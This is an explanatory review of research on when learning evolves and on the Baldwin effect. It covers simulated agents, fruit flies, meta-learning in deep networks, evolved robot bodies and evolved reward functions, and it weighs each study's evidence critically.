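Lange and Sprekeler's agent chooses between two options T times in its life. The safe option always gives a reward of 0. The risky option gives an average reward of μ, which stays the same for life but varies between lives, with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of σp. Lives therefore differ more when σp is large. Individual rewards from the risky option vary around μ with a standard deviation of σl. The agent needs many tries to estimate μ when σl is large, and Lange and Sprekeler use σl as a measure of how complex the task is.

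Suppose the agent tries the risky option n times and then stays with whichever option looks better. Its expected total is

−n + E[(T − n) × μ × p(μ̂ > 0)]

The first term is the loss from exploring, which averages one unit per try. The second is what the agent gains from its remaining T − n choices. Here μ̂ is the agent's estimate of μ, p(μ̂ > 0) is the chance that it then chooses the risky option, and E is the average over all possible lives. The best n maximizes the whole expression. If the best n is zero, the agent should always take the safe option, so it never learns what the risky one yields.

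The table works this out for σl = 3. An agent that never explores earns 0.

| Differences between lives (σp) | Lifetime of 100 choices | Lifetime of 1,000 choices |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Don't explore | Don't explore |
| 1 | Don't explore | Explore 22 times, earn 25 |
| 2 | Explore 6 times, earn 22 | Explore 22 times, earn 332 |

When σp is 1, the risky option is better in about one lifetime in six, but an agent with 100 choices should still ignore it, because finding out whether it is better would lose more on average than the knowledge would gain. Learning could lose more than it gains even if a single try revealed μ exactly. With σp at 0.5 and a lifetime of 100 choices, that try would lose 1 on average, and the knowledge would gain only 0.4.

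A small increase in how much lives differ can shift the best strategy from a fixed response to several rounds of exploration. With σl = 3 and 100 choices, the best number of tries is zero when σp is 1.2 and four or five when it is 1.3.

Lange and Sprekeler then trained neural networks on this task, using an outer loop to set the weights over many simulated lives. Within a life the weights stayed fixed, and a network could adapt only through its changing internal activity, a kind of memory. The trained networks explored in roughly the conditions where they should in theory, and otherwise always took the safe option. Near the boundary, where learning was slightly better in theory, some of 1,000 networks that differed only in their random starting points explored and learned, while the others never tried the risky option. Away from the boundary, all 1,000 behaved alike.

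The same pattern appeared in a maze with three rewards. The smallest was always in the same place, the middle one could be in any of five places, and the largest could be in any of 11. Agents trained for very short lives walked straight to the smallest reward every time. With longer lives they searched for the middle reward, and with still longer ones for the largest. Agents trained for one length of life did worse when their lives were longer or shorter.

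In Hinton and Nowlan's model, learning matters most when the problem is hard. Their target stays the same, so later generations can partly inherit what earlier ones learned slowly. When the answer differs from life to life, the genes can only store the response that works best on average, and a hard problem becomes a reason to give up learning. A fixed response therefore doesn't prove that the environment was stable or that any ancestor learned the behaviour.

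These networks show which strategy is best and whether training can find it, but the outer loop adjusted their weights by gradient descent rather than by selection among mutants. *A neural network model for the evolution of learning in changing environments* (2024) used evolving networks, and efficient learning evolved there too. However, a longer learning period did not always improve performance, because some evolved networks learned less effectively than others.

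### Flies in a changing world

Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo (2019) write in *Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment* that theorists largely agree that the predictability and timescale of change determine when learning evolves. They add that modelers define "change" in different ways, and that comparing living species is a poor test because nobody knows what conditions their ancestors faced. Experimenters who breed animals for many generations can set those conditions themselves.

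Aimee Dunlap studied how environmental change affects the evolution of learning in fruit flies, in work she published with Stephens as *Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference* (2009). Her doctoral thesis, *Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory* (2009), describes a 30-generation experiment that varied how consistently the same action was best, which she called fixity, and how reliably a fly's experience predicted the best action.

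In the simplest case, an inborn choice is right as often as the usual best action is still best (fixity), and a learned choice is right as often as experience is correct (reliability). Learning is then better than instinct if reliability is higher than fixity. For example, if experience is right 80 per cent of the time, learning is better when the usual best action is best only 60 per cent of the time, but worse when it is best 95 per cent of the time. Predicting whether learning will evolve therefore requires both numbers, and Dunlap-Lehtilä found that the two together did determine when it evolved.

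Another of her experiments varied the reliability of smells and colours separately. After 40 generations, flies had become better at learning about the cues that were reliable in their environment. Like the robots among light and dark walls, they had inherited a tendency to learn from particular evidence.

Mery and Kawecki's flies became better learners in an unchanging world, but they began with only a weak innate preference. Their result therefore doesn't contradict the theory, which compares learning with an instinct that is already good. If the experiment had continued until the flies innately chose the right fruit almost every time, selection for learning should have faded. If learning reduced fitness in any way, selection would then have favoured flies that learned less.

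## Does the Baldwin effect appear in modern deep networks?

Only part of the Baldwin effect appears in modern deep networks. Evolution can prepare these networks to learn faster, but experiments have not yet shown a complete learned behaviour becoming innate in them. A deep network is a neural network with several layers of units between its inputs and outputs. It usually learns by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest.

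Researchers have used the name "Baldwin effect" for three different changes in deep networks. After many generations, descendants of the goats on the hillside might learn to avoid the poisonous plant after fewer mouthfuls, avoid it more often before they had ever tasted it, or survive almost as well if they couldn't learn at all. These changes don't have to occur together. A goat with a more sensitive stomach learns sooner, but it still eats the plant the first time. Faster learning is therefore weaker evidence of genetic assimilation than better behaviour at birth or less dependence on learning.

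### Evolving a starting point

Fernando, Sygnowski and colleagues (2018), in *Meta-Learning by the Baldwin Effect*, brought the early models' idea to deep networks. Meta-learning means improving a learner over many tasks, so that it learns new tasks of the same kind quickly. Their method has five steps:

1. The program takes a set of genomes from the population. Each holds a network's starting weights and its learning settings, such as the learning rate.
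2. It draws several tasks at random and makes a fresh copy of each network for every task.
3. Each copy learns its task by a fixed number of steps of gradient descent.
4. The program scores the copies and adds up the scores to get the genome's fitness.
5. Fitter genomes leave more offspring, with random mutations. The offspring inherit the starting weights, and the program discards everything the copies learned.

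In the first test, each task was to predict points on a sine wave with its own height (between 0.1 and 5) and starting point. A network took five steps of gradient descent on ten points from the wave, then predicted ten others. The networks had two hidden layers of 40 units and fewer than 2,000 weights, which is tiny by today's standards. They learned new waves much faster than a network that had been trained on many waves in the ordinary way.

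After 20,000 generations, an evolved network produced a sine wave before any learning. Fernando and colleagues count this as genetic assimilation, and it is their most direct evidence for it. But the average of all the waves a network might have to learn is itself a sine wave, with a height of about 1.6. A network that couldn't learn would do best by always producing this average, and its squared error would be only about 30 per cent lower than if it always output zero. So evolution can store what the waves have in common, but each network still has to learn the height and starting point of its own wave.

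### How MAML differs

Fernando and colleagues compared their method with Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning (MAML), which Chelsea Finn and colleagues had published in 2017. MAML also looks for starting weights from which a network learns quickly, but it finds them by calculus. With one learning step, it chooses the starting weights θ that minimize the average over tasks of

L(θ′), where θ′ = θ − α∇L(θ)

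Here L is the error on a task, α is the learning rate, and ∇L(θ) is the direction in which the error rises fastest. MAML evaluates a starting point by the error of the learned weights, θ′.

Suppose a network has a single weight, the best value for the task is 10, and one learning step moves the weight a tenth of the way there. A weight that starts at 4 ends at 4.6, and one that starts at 5 ends at 5.5, so raising the starting weight by 1 raises the result by 0.9. MAML calculates this 0.9 by working backwards through the learning step and uses it to adjust the starting weight. A genetic algorithm tries both starting weights and keeps the one that does better after learning.

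Working backwards requires second derivatives, which describe how the slope of the error itself changes, and the calculation becomes impractical after many learning steps. Evolution needs only a score, so the networks can take any number of steps. The genome can also include settings that are hard to adjust with calculus. On the sine waves, evolution reached about the same accuracy as MAML, though Fernando and colleagues acknowledge that MAML needs less data in simple cases. *ES-MAML* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2019) combined the two approaches by keeping MAML's aim but searching for the starting weights with evolution strategies, which try random variations and move towards the successful ones. This was competitive with existing methods and often needed fewer trials to adapt.

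A network can also learn a task quickly because it has little left to learn. *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?* (2019) tested this in networks trained with MAML by preventing some layers from changing during learning. It found that MAML worked mainly because the starting weights already contained useful features, which changed little when the network learned a new task. MAML uses no selection, so this isn't a Baldwin effect, but it shows why studies that measure learning speed should also measure what the network can do before it learns.

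### Cheetahs that run both ways

In their second set of tests, Fernando and colleagues evolved 500 networks that controlled a simulated cheetah. Each lifetime had ten episodes of 30 simulated seconds, with about 75 learning steps per episode. Fitness was the total reward over all ten episodes, so a cheetah that learned slowly lost reward while it was learning. The genome also specified the 12 movements the cheetah could choose from.

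In one task, the cheetah had to run forwards and backwards in alternate episodes, and could tell the correct direction only from its rewards. In the other, it had to match a target speed that rose by 0.2 with each episode. The table ranks the three kinds of evolution by the fitness they reached.

| Inheritance | Changing direction | Rising speed |
|---|---|---|
| Baldwinian (learning, but only the original genome passes on) | 1st | 2nd |
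| No learning | 2nd | 3rd |
| Lamarckian (learned weights pass on) | 3rd | 1st |

In the direction task, the Lamarckian cheetahs only ran backwards. Fernando and colleagues explain that weights learned for one speed are a good starting point for a slightly higher speed, but weights learned for running backwards are a bad one for running forwards. They conclude that Baldwinian evolution is better when tasks are varied or change quickly, and Lamarckian evolution is better when tasks are similar. Sasaki and Tokoro had found the same advantage for Darwinian inheritance in a changing environment.

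The evidence for this is thin, because the direction task had only five runs: two Baldwinian, two Lamarckian and one without learning. The Lamarckian cheetahs not only passed on their learned weights but also kept them from one episode to the next, whereas the Baldwinian cheetahs returned to their inherited weights each time. Either difference could have caused the failure. Resetting the Lamarckian cheetahs between episodes would show which one did.

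A much larger comparison, though not of neural networks, suggests that Lamarckian inheritance can also do worse when the task stays the same. Benito, Lutzeyer and Doerr (2026), in *A Fresh Look at Lamarckian Evolution and the Baldwin Effect*, ran 540,000 trials on the problem of finding the largest set of points in a graph such that no two are linked. On one collection of large graphs, Baldwinian evolution found sets of 42.1 points on average, Lamarckian evolution 37.8, and evolution without learning 30.7. Learning could only delete points, and Lamarckian offspring inherited every deletion, which may explain the Lamarckian disadvantage. On a second problem, where learning could make changes in both directions, Baldwinian and Lamarckian evolution did about equally well.

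The cheetahs did not replace learning with instinct, as their learning rates show. In the direction task, the rates rose to between 0.005 and 0.01 under Baldwinian evolution and fell to 0.00001 under Lamarckian evolution. In Watson and Wiles's simulation, by contrast, the learning rate eventually fell. Fernando and colleagues point out that full assimilation was impossible in the direction task, because no fixed behaviour can succeed in both directions. They also gave each weight a gene that determined whether learning could change it, modelled on Hinton and Nowlan's plastic alleles, but this improved neither learning nor final performance.

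In their view, the cheetahs inherited strong biases that let them quickly learn to run in either direction. Testing the evolved cheetahs with learning switched off, as Carse and Oreland did with their foragers, would show how much of the running was innate.

### Faster learning without better behaviour at birth

Networks can evolve to learn faster without performing any better before training. Midler and Vazquez (2026), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, used almost the same method as Fernando and colleagues, but with a single fixed task. In each generation, every network trained by gradient descent, and the three that performed best afterwards became the parents. Their offspring inherited the weights their parents had before training, with small random changes.

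The first task was to keep a pole upright on a moving platform. Evolution alone and gradient descent alone both produced networks that balanced it for the full 1,000 time steps. After 2,000 generations of the combined method, the networks balanced the pole for 5.3 steps on average, no better than the 6.9 of untrained networks. The combined method did not find an innate solution, although evolution alone had found one. Even so, the failed networks' moves resembled those of the successful evolved networks far more than those of untrained ones.

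In the second task, networks had to learn which attributes go with which items, for example that a canary can grow, move, fly and sing. Each generation had 100 networks, which trained for 100 passes through the data. The error stayed flat or rose over 4,000 generations. But when Midler and Vazquez trained the evolved networks for longer, the networks reached more than 99 per cent accuracy after 148 passes, compared with 1,597 for networks that had not evolved.

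The evolved networks also learned in a different order. An ordinary network first separates plants from animals, then birds from fish, and finally one bird from another. Over the course of evolution, the networks began to make all three distinctions at about the same time, and in late generations they no longer learned them in the usual stages during training either.

Selection may not have caused these changes. The first networks had weights between −0.1 and 0.1, and each generation added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. Without selection, 4,000 generations of this noise would give the weights a standard deviation of about 0.63, roughly ten times the original spread. Networks with very small weights tend to learn slowly and in stages, because little of the signal gets through their layers at first. Larger weights could therefore explain both the faster learning and the missing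 stages. To test this, a researcher could choose parents at random for 4,000 generations and then measure how fast their descendants learn.

In the reviews that *eLife* published with the article, one reviewer asked for a similar comparison to show how much selection contributed. The other suspected that evolution had simply made the network's internal responses to different items more distinct, which would make the task easier to learn. This reviewer also expected the results to depend strongly on how much training each generation received, and considered the method a rediscovery of ES-MAML and of Fernando and colleagues' work. The journal's editors called the study useful but its evidence incomplete.

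The figure of 148 passes also had a standard deviation of zero, so the tests probably retrained a single evolved network many times. If so, the probability of a chance result that Midler and Vazquez report, below 5 × 10^−38, doesn't measure how much the outcome would vary if they repeated the evolution.

### Bodies that make learning easier

Evolution can also make a behaviour easier to learn by changing the body. In *Embodied intelligence via learning and evolution*, Gupta, Savarese and colleagues (2021) evolved simulated creatures with a head and up to ten limbs. Each creature's genome specified only its body. Each newborn received a neural network with random weights and had 5 million interactions with its environment to learn to move. Some populations lived on flat ground, some on rough ground, and some had to push a box across rough ground.

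Each run began with 576 different bodies. The program repeatedly picked four at random, chose the one that performed best at the end of its training, added a mutated copy of it to the population, and removed the oldest body. A run trained about 4,000 bodies over an average of ten generations.

Gupta and colleagues measured how long creatures took to reach the 75th percentile of the first population's performance. Within ten generations, the average time fell by half in the ancestral lines of the 100 best final creatures. In one line, the eighth-generation creature ended up performing twice as well as its first-generation ancestor, and it reached the ancestor's final level in a fifth of the time.

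They called this a stronger form of the Baldwin effect because faster learning evolved without direct selection for speed: fitness depended only on performance at the end of training. They attribute the faster learning to evolution favouring stable bodies that use less energy, which they say are both better at moving and easier to control.

But a better body can reach a fixed level sooner without learning any faster. Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping the Evolutionary Dynamics of Robot Morphology via Adaptive Control Learning*, describe a learning curve with two separate numbers:

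performance = A × tanh(αC/C*)

A is the highest performance the body allows, α is how fast learning approaches that ceiling, C is the amount of training so far, and C* is the amount needed for learning to level off. Suppose one body trains until it reaches 99 per cent of its ceiling. By this formula, a second body with twice the ceiling and the same α reaches the same performance in about a fifth of the time. Gupta and colleagues' eighth-generation creature has these same figures, so its apparent gain in speed could come entirely from its higher ceiling.

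Song and colleagues criticized the result for another reason. They evolved soft robots made of elastic blocks and found that, among bodies good at carrying a box, learning speed was almost unrelated to how well the robot could eventually perform (a correlation of 0.05). In one comparison, a fast learner led after 1,000 rounds of training, a common stopping point, but a slower learner later overtook it and finished much better. Stopping training early therefore makes selection favour fast learners over bodies with more potential. Song and colleagues argue that Gupta and colleagues' learning curves were still rising when training ended, and that the Baldwin effect in evolving bodies is an artefact of stopping too soon.

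The two groups disagree about the curves, since Gupta and colleagues wrote that theirs "largely saturate" within the 5 million interactions. Song and colleagues also used different robots and tasks, so their experiments were not an exact replication. But if they are right, "artefact" is still too strong a word. Animals also have limited time to learn, and Mayley argued that behaviour becomes innate only when learning has some such disadvantage. Song and colleagues' result undermines the claim that speed evolved without selection for it, but the usual account of the Baldwin effect requires such selection.

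Better bodies can even make learning more important. Luo, Miras and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing robot evolution through Lamarckian principles*, compared robots that inherited learned controllers with robots that did not. An earlier version of the work, *Lamarck's Revenge* (2023), measured each robot's fitness before and after learning. The gain from learning grew steadily over the generations in both groups, and it grew more than in robots whose bodies could not evolve. Genetic assimilation should eventually shrink this gain.

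### What the experiments measured

The table separates the three changes that researchers have called a Baldwin effect.

| Experiment | Speed of learning | Performance before learning | Dependence on learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fernando and colleagues, sine waves | Similar to MAML | The network already produced a sine wave | Remained, because every wave differed |
| Fernando and colleagues, cheetah direction | Learning rate rose | Biased, but with no separate score | Remained, because the direction changed |
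| Midler and Vazquez, items and attributes | From 1,597 passes to 148 | No better, or worse | Remained |
| Gupta and colleagues, evolved bodies | Time to a fixed level halved | Controllers started at random | Complete, by design |

None of these experiments found that dependence on learning decreased, but their designs gave it little chance to. Each lifetime brought a different sine wave, and the direction the cheetah had to run changed even within a lifetime, so learning remained necessary, as it did in the varied environments used by Chalmers and by Lange and Sprekeler. Gupta and colleagues' creatures could not inherit a controller, so each had to learn one. Midler and Vazquez's task stayed the same and their networks could inherit a full solution, but fitness depended only on performance after training, so a network gained no advantage from performing well at birth.

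In *Evolutionary Meta-Learning in Neural Networks as a Neutral Testing Ground*, the philosopher Daniel Grimmer shows how much the timing matters by imagining young birds that must learn to recognize predators and have a small chance of dying at every mistake. If that chance is 1 per cent, a bird that makes 100 mistakes while learning has a 37 per cent chance of surviving to adulthood, and one that makes 50 has a 61 per cent chance. The two may be equally skilled as adults, so a program that tests only adults would give them the same score.

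In this model, leaving aside differences in the number of offspring, the logarithm of fitness depends on the total number of mistakes. Grimmer proves that selection then optimizes the same objective as MAML++, a later version of MAML that counts performance at every step of learning instead of only the last. A bird can reduce its mistakes by inheriting knowledge of predators or a better way of learning about them. Which evolves depends on the environment, and Grimmer proposes using such simulations to test philosophical theories about how much of the human mind is innate. The proof concerns what selection favours under these assumptions, so it doesn't show that a population of deep networks would evolve innate knowledge.

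### Later uses of the name

Engineers also use the name for methods that evolve good learners, whether or not anything learned becomes innate. In *Evolutionary Optimization of Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, Wong, Ooi and colleagues (2023) evolved networks that solve equations from physics. Evolution shaped the hidden layers, and only the output layer learned. On one equation, describing how a substance spreads and reacts, their networks were 70 times as accurate as gradient-based meta-learning and needed 700 times less computation. Part of that gain arises because, for many equations, the program can calculate the output layer's best weights exactly in one step. It recalculates them for each equation, so they can never become innate.

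In *Neuroevolution Arena*, Ge and Cheng (2026) used a similar division in a simulated world of up to 10,000 competing cells, each with its own network. In one version, the first layer evolved and the later layers learned. Ge and Cheng warn that such a division doesn't by itself demonstrate a Baldwin effect, and that demonstrating one would require separate experiments to establish causation.

*Neural Thickets* (2026) extends the comparison to networks trained at large scale on general data. It reports that many slightly altered versions of such a network are experts at particular tasks, and compares the network to a genome that is a small change away from useful adaptations. This resembles the result of the Baldwin effect but not the process, because ordinary training doesn't select among learners by how well they do after learning.

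In *Personality Requires Struggle* (Resendez Prado, 2026), evolved networks adjusted a chess program's choice of moves. After 50 generations, the ten populations whose networks also learned during each game differed more from one another in their choice of moves than the ten whose networks did not, although the difference was statistically significant in only some tests. Resendez Prado does not call this a full demonstration of the Baldwin effect, because the runs were too short to follow genetic assimilation, which might take hundreds of generations.

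## What do evolved reward functions come to reward?

Evolved reward functions mostly come to reward eating and whatever usually leads to eating in the agents' particular world, which can include opening an empty box, searching neglected places or approaching a dangerous pit. An evolved reward function is a rule, shaped by an outer selection process, that determines which outcomes a learning agent counts as good. Ackley and Littman evolved an early example, their evaluation network, but closely followed the genes behind it in only one long-lived population. Later researchers used selection or a systematic search to choose the reward function, then examined which outcomes it rewarded.

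### Inherited teachers

Nolfi and Parisi's robots searched an arena with dark or bright walls and taught themselves using inherited targets for their wheel outputs, a more specific signal than a reward. The targets alone were not enough to make them search well. Nolfi and Floreano report that when the robots started from random driving weights, their wheel outputs moved steadily closer to the targets, but they still searched poorly all their lives.

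Robots that steered directly by the targets also did less well, possibly because learning moves a robot's output only part of the way to its target in a lifetime. If the ideal output is 0.7 and a robot starts at 0.5, a target of 0.9 may get it to 0.7 sooner than a target of 0.7 would. An inherited target can therefore look wrong on its own and still work well for learning.

In *Evolving Self-Taught Neural Networks*, Le (2019) gave the same kind of inherited teacher to agents that competed for food. Twenty agents shared a square world 640 units wide, with 50 pieces of food in one region. The agents could see food only when it was very close. Le ran each version 30 times, for 100 generations of 5,000 steps each.

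When the food lay straight ahead of the starting area, agents that both evolved and taught themselves each ate about 40 more pieces than agents that only evolved. When it lay off to one side, agents that only evolved ate nothing, while those that also taught themselves came to find it. Agents that taught themselves but received new random weights in every generation did worse in both worlds than agents that did both.

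Le suggests that learning made the agents' movements more random at first, so that a few reached the food by luck. The design also allows a simpler explanation. An agent with fixed weights that sees no food keeps repeating the same move, like an agent stuck against a wall in Ackley and Littman's world. It goes straight or turns in a small circle, and neither leads to food off to one side. A self-taught agent can begin by turning and later switch to going straight. If this is what happened, the inherited teacher acted mainly as a timer, as it seems to have done in Robinson and Bullinaria's foragers, and didn't mark anything as good or bad. Examining the evolved targets would help to settle this, but Le did not do so.

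### The best reward for a given learner

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned the question in this section's title into a search problem. They separate fitness from reward. Fitness, F, scores a whole life from outside, and the agent doesn't learn from it. Reward, r, is the signal the agent does learn from. For a given kind of learner and a given range of environments, the optimal reward function is

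r* = the r that maximizes E[F(h)]

Here h is the history of one life, meaning everything the agent senses and does while it learns from r in a randomly chosen environment. E is the average over many such lives. To find r*, a researcher takes a candidate reward, lets many newborn agents learn from it for a lifetime, averages their fitness, and repeats this for the next candidate.

One of the candidates rewards fitness itself. For the goats, it would reward only the birth of a kid, so a young goat would get no feedback about what it eats. Because the search includes this candidate, the winner can't do worse than it. The experiments can show how much better the winner does and what it rewards.

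In one experiment by Singh and colleagues, an agent gains fitness only by eating, but it can't eat while thirsty. Of the 3,240 reward functions they tried, all those that beat the best fitness-based reward penalized thirst, although drinking itself adds no fitness. The best penalty was 0.04 per step. Some other rewards made drinking so attractive that the agents ate too little.

The other experiment uses a six-by-six grid with boxes in two of its corners. A closed box holds food. When the agent opens it, the box is half-open for one step, which is the agent's only chance to eat. Then the box is fully open and the food escapes. An open box has a 10 per cent chance of closing at each step. Each meal adds 1 to fitness. The boxes stay in place for a lifetime, but their positions differ between lifetimes.

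Singh and colleagues tested 54,000 reward functions in two versions of this world. In one, food is available throughout a life of 10,000 steps. In the other, a life lasts 20,000 steps and the boxes are empty for the first half. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, list the winners:

| Situation | Best reward, food throughout | Best fitness-based reward, food throughout | Best reward, food in second half only |
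|---|---|---|---|
| Just ate, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Just ate, other box closed | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, other open | 0.2 | −0.005 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, other closed | 0.1 | −0.005 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both open | −0.01 | −0.005 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, one open, one closed | −0.05 | −0.005 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, both closed | −0.02 | −0.005 | −0.05 |

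When food is available throughout an agent's life, opening a box and eating from it earns a reward of 0.2 + 0.7 = 0.9 if the other box is open, but only 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4 if the other is closed. Fitness rises by 1 either way. The higher reward encourages the agent to hurry to the second box before the first one closes. This is a good strategy because an open box takes ten steps on average to close, which is longer than the average walk between boxes. Agents with the fitness-based reward mostly waited beside one box.

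When food appears only in the second half of life, the best reward function penalises hunger less when a box is half-open (−0.01 instead of −0.05), even while the boxes are empty. Agents therefore learn where the boxes are and how to open them before there is anything to eat, and they feed at nearly their full rate as soon as food appears. The fitness-based reward scores all states in the first half of life the same, so it gives agents no incentive to open the boxes before food appears.

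The reward for opening boxes has to be the right size, though. With some of the losing reward functions, agents kept both boxes open even more of the time but didn't stop to eat.

The researchers tested the candidate reward functions one by one, so nothing evolved in these experiments. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards*, a later paper, points out that such an exhaustive search does not scale. The results show which rewards selection would favour, but not whether mutation and selection would find them. Singh and colleagues also chose to let the reward depend on the state of the boxes, and they set the rate at which the boxes closed so that running between them would be worthwhile.

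### Why a reward for fitness alone can fail

In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) argue that rewards that differ from fitness can help because the learner is limited. Their agent looks for a worm at the end of one of three short corridors. When it eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of another corridor. Fitness is the number of worms eaten. The agent is rewarded both for eating and for taking an action it hasn't taken recently in the same situation.

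In one version, the agent can see the worm but plans only a limited number of steps ahead, and finding a path to the worm may require planning up to eight. If the worm is too far away, an agent rewarded only for eating has no reason to prefer one move to another. Adding a reward for neglected actions makes it search systematically. With the best mixture of the two rewards, some agents did at least as well as agents that planned two steps further but were rewarded only for eating. The mixture didn't help agents that planned eight steps or more, because they could already find a path to every worm, or agents that planned zero steps, because they moved at random whatever the reward.

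In another version, the agent can plan arbitrarily far ahead, but it can't see the worm until reaching it and doesn't remember which corridors it has checked.

| Agent | Worms per 10,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Reward for eating alone | 0.09 |
| Random movement | 60 |
| Best mixture | 745 |
| Remembers which corridors it has checked | 1,153 |

The agent rewarded only for eating does worst because it gets stuck expecting food where it found food before. The best mixture gives a weight of 0.147 to eating and 0.989 to actions the agent hasn't taken recently. By Sorg and colleagues' formula, repeating an action last taken ten steps ago earns 0.89, six times the reward for eating a worm. Sorg and colleagues chose this reward function solely for how many worms the agent ate, but someone who saw only the function would conclude that the agent's main goal was to explore.

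Singh and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits would gain nothing from a reward that differs from fitness. They quote a related argument by the economists Samuelson and Swinkels that an agent that fully understood the world would do best by valuing only descendants, but one that doesn't may do better if it also values eating and sex. In the world of boxes, the main limit is time. With a long enough life in stable conditions, even a simple reward for eating would eventually lead to the best behaviour.

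So a mismatch between reward and fitness may make up for something the learner can't do, and isn't necessarily a defect. If it does, the same reward would probably hold back a learner with a better memory. But some rewards also work in other environments. Sorg and colleagues built two worlds, each with an area where the agent's predictions failed. The cause was a dark room in one world and a strong fan in the other. In both, the best reward penalized the agent for going where its predictions had been wrong. In the world with the fan, the agent got 782 worms per 10,000 steps with the reward chosen for the dark room, nearly as many as the 806 it got with the reward chosen for that world.

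### Rewards that evolve through births and deaths

In embodied evolution, agents reproduce according to what happens to them in a shared world, without a central program that ranks them. The neuroscientist Kenji Doya and colleagues studied this with Cyber Rodents, small robots that chase battery packs to recharge. Doya describes an experiment on how evolution can help the robots learn to catch the packs, with a reward for each one caught.

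Several of these studies combined evolved rewards with ones the researchers set. According to Singh and colleagues, Uchibe and Doya (2008) used the researchers' rewards as constraints and the evolved rewards to set the objective. In the same year, Elfwing and others evolved shaping rewards, which can speed up learning without changing which behaviour is best. Later, in *Darwinian embodied evolution of the learning ability for survival*, Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya let several virtual agents take turns in each robot, and evolved the agents' reward functions together with their learning settings and their rule for choosing among basic behaviours.

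Kanagawa and Doya (2024), in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action*, let the whole reward function evolve, starting from weights near zero. Their simulated agents gain energy by eating. The more energy an agent has, the more likely it is to reproduce and the less likely to die. At each step,

reward = food weight × pieces eaten + 0.01 × movement weight × force of movement

Children inherit both weights, with random changes, but start life with a random neural network. They therefore have no innate behaviour that could shield the goals from selection, as may have happened in Ackley and Littman's world.

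After ten million steps, or 300 to 400 generations, all five populations had a positive food weight, mostly above 4 on a scale from −10 to 10. The movement weight was strongly positive in two populations and slightly negative in three. A negative weight saves energy, since moving at full force roughly triples an agent's energy use. Kanagawa and Doya guess that a positive weight gets newborns moving before they have found any food. This may matter because an agent lives for 6,310 steps on average and updates its network only once every 1,024 steps, which gives it about six chances to improve.

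They then varied the supply of food:

| Where food appears | Average lifetime (steps) | Food weight | Movement weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere in the standard arena | 6,310 | Strongly positive | Strongly positive or slightly negative |
| Anywhere in a larger arena | 5,718 | Positive | Either sign, slightly lower |
| Anywhere in a smaller arena | 120,668 | Slightly positive | No clear direction |
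| Around the centre | 74,318 | Hardly evolved | Hardly evolved |
| Around one corner, then the next | 6,794 | Positive | Mostly negative |

Agents evolved little reward for food where it was easy to find. Kanagawa and Doya argue that selection was weak there because agents could feed themselves without much help from their rewards. Evolution also had less time, since ten million steps span only about 85 average lifetimes in the small arena, compared with about 1,600 in the standard one.

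Other experiments added worse kinds of food. When some pieces gave only a fifth of the usual energy, the weight on them ended up anywhere from negative to positive. A negative weight may be useful if it makes agents concentrate on better food. The weight on poisonous food was positive in most populations, although each piece cost the agent energy. (The paper gives the loss as 0.4 in one place and 0.6 in another, compared with a gain of 1 from ordinary food.)

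The mistake was tolerable because an agent that eats everything still gains at least 0.6 per piece on average if there are three pieces of ordinary food for each piece of poison. With so few chances to learn, an agent may also learn to eat everything sooner than it could learn to tell food from poison. But the result could be due to chance, since "most" of five populations may mean three, and five coin tosses give at least three heads half the time. Kanagawa and Doya conclude that the reward for the main food is stable, while rewards for less important things can drift in many directions.

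### Fear, company and dangerous pits

An animal can't learn from an encounter that kills it, so fear of predators seems an obvious thing to inherit. *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (Kanagawa and Doya, 2025) tested this by adding predators that also learn and evolve. The reward function now includes weights for seeing prey and for seeing predators. A prey agent with a weight of −20 on predators loses one point of reward for each step that a predator is at half the maximum closeness.

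Fear dominated in three of the five populations. In the other two, most prey had a positive weight on predators and a strongly positive weight on other prey. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that gathering in groups replaced individual escape. In one population, both types coexisted for millions of steps. The fearful prey kept apart and turned away from predators more sharply, while the others formed larger groups. The fearful prey came to outnumber the others between steps eight and nine million. Grouping could explain why some prey no longer needed fear, but not why they were attracted to predators. Perhaps the weight on predators drifted once it mattered less.

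Prey evolved stronger fear and a stronger liking for company when the predators had wider mouths and so caught prey more easily. When food was more plentiful, most prey had a positive reward weight on predators, even though there were more predators. However, this result comes from only five of 13 runs, because extinctions were frequent in that setting, and the surviving populations may have been unusual.

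Predators with the widest mouths tended to evolve a negative reward for eating, although they starve if they don't eat. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that restraint keeps the prey from collapsing, and in one run greedy predators did die out after prey numbers crashed. But a greedy predator keeps all the extra food it eats and shares the later shortage with every other predator, so selection between individuals should still favour greed. Chance may also explain the negative reward, since there were only about 22 predators at a time. By Harvey's measure, 2sN, chance outweighs any selective advantage (s) smaller than about 2 per cent in a population (N) of that size.

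In the last experiment, stationary pits replaced the predators. An agent lost 10 units of energy each time it fell into a pit, and it needed 20 to 30 units to reproduce. All five populations that survived evolved a positive weight on seeing a pit. Kanagawa and Doya found that food tended to collect around the pits, so a pit was a sign of food. Many agents died in the pits, but some survived three or four falls.

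This is stronger evidence than the poison result, because the chance of five coin tosses all coming up heads is only 1 in 32. The attraction may also sustain itself, because if every agent avoided the pits, uneaten food would pile up there and the first agent to approach would do very well.

Kanagawa and Doya attribute the difference between pits and predators to the fact that predators hunt, kill and multiply. But the food around the pits alone could explain it. A researcher could test this by removing any food that appears near a pit and seeing whether fear of pits then evolves.

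### Rewards that change or matter less

A reward for harmful behaviour need not last if the reward function can still change. *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (2025) describes a simulated ecosystem in which the reward function changes while the agents learn. The population gave up a behaviour that was rewarding at first but proved harmful, and it responded appropriately when new items appeared.

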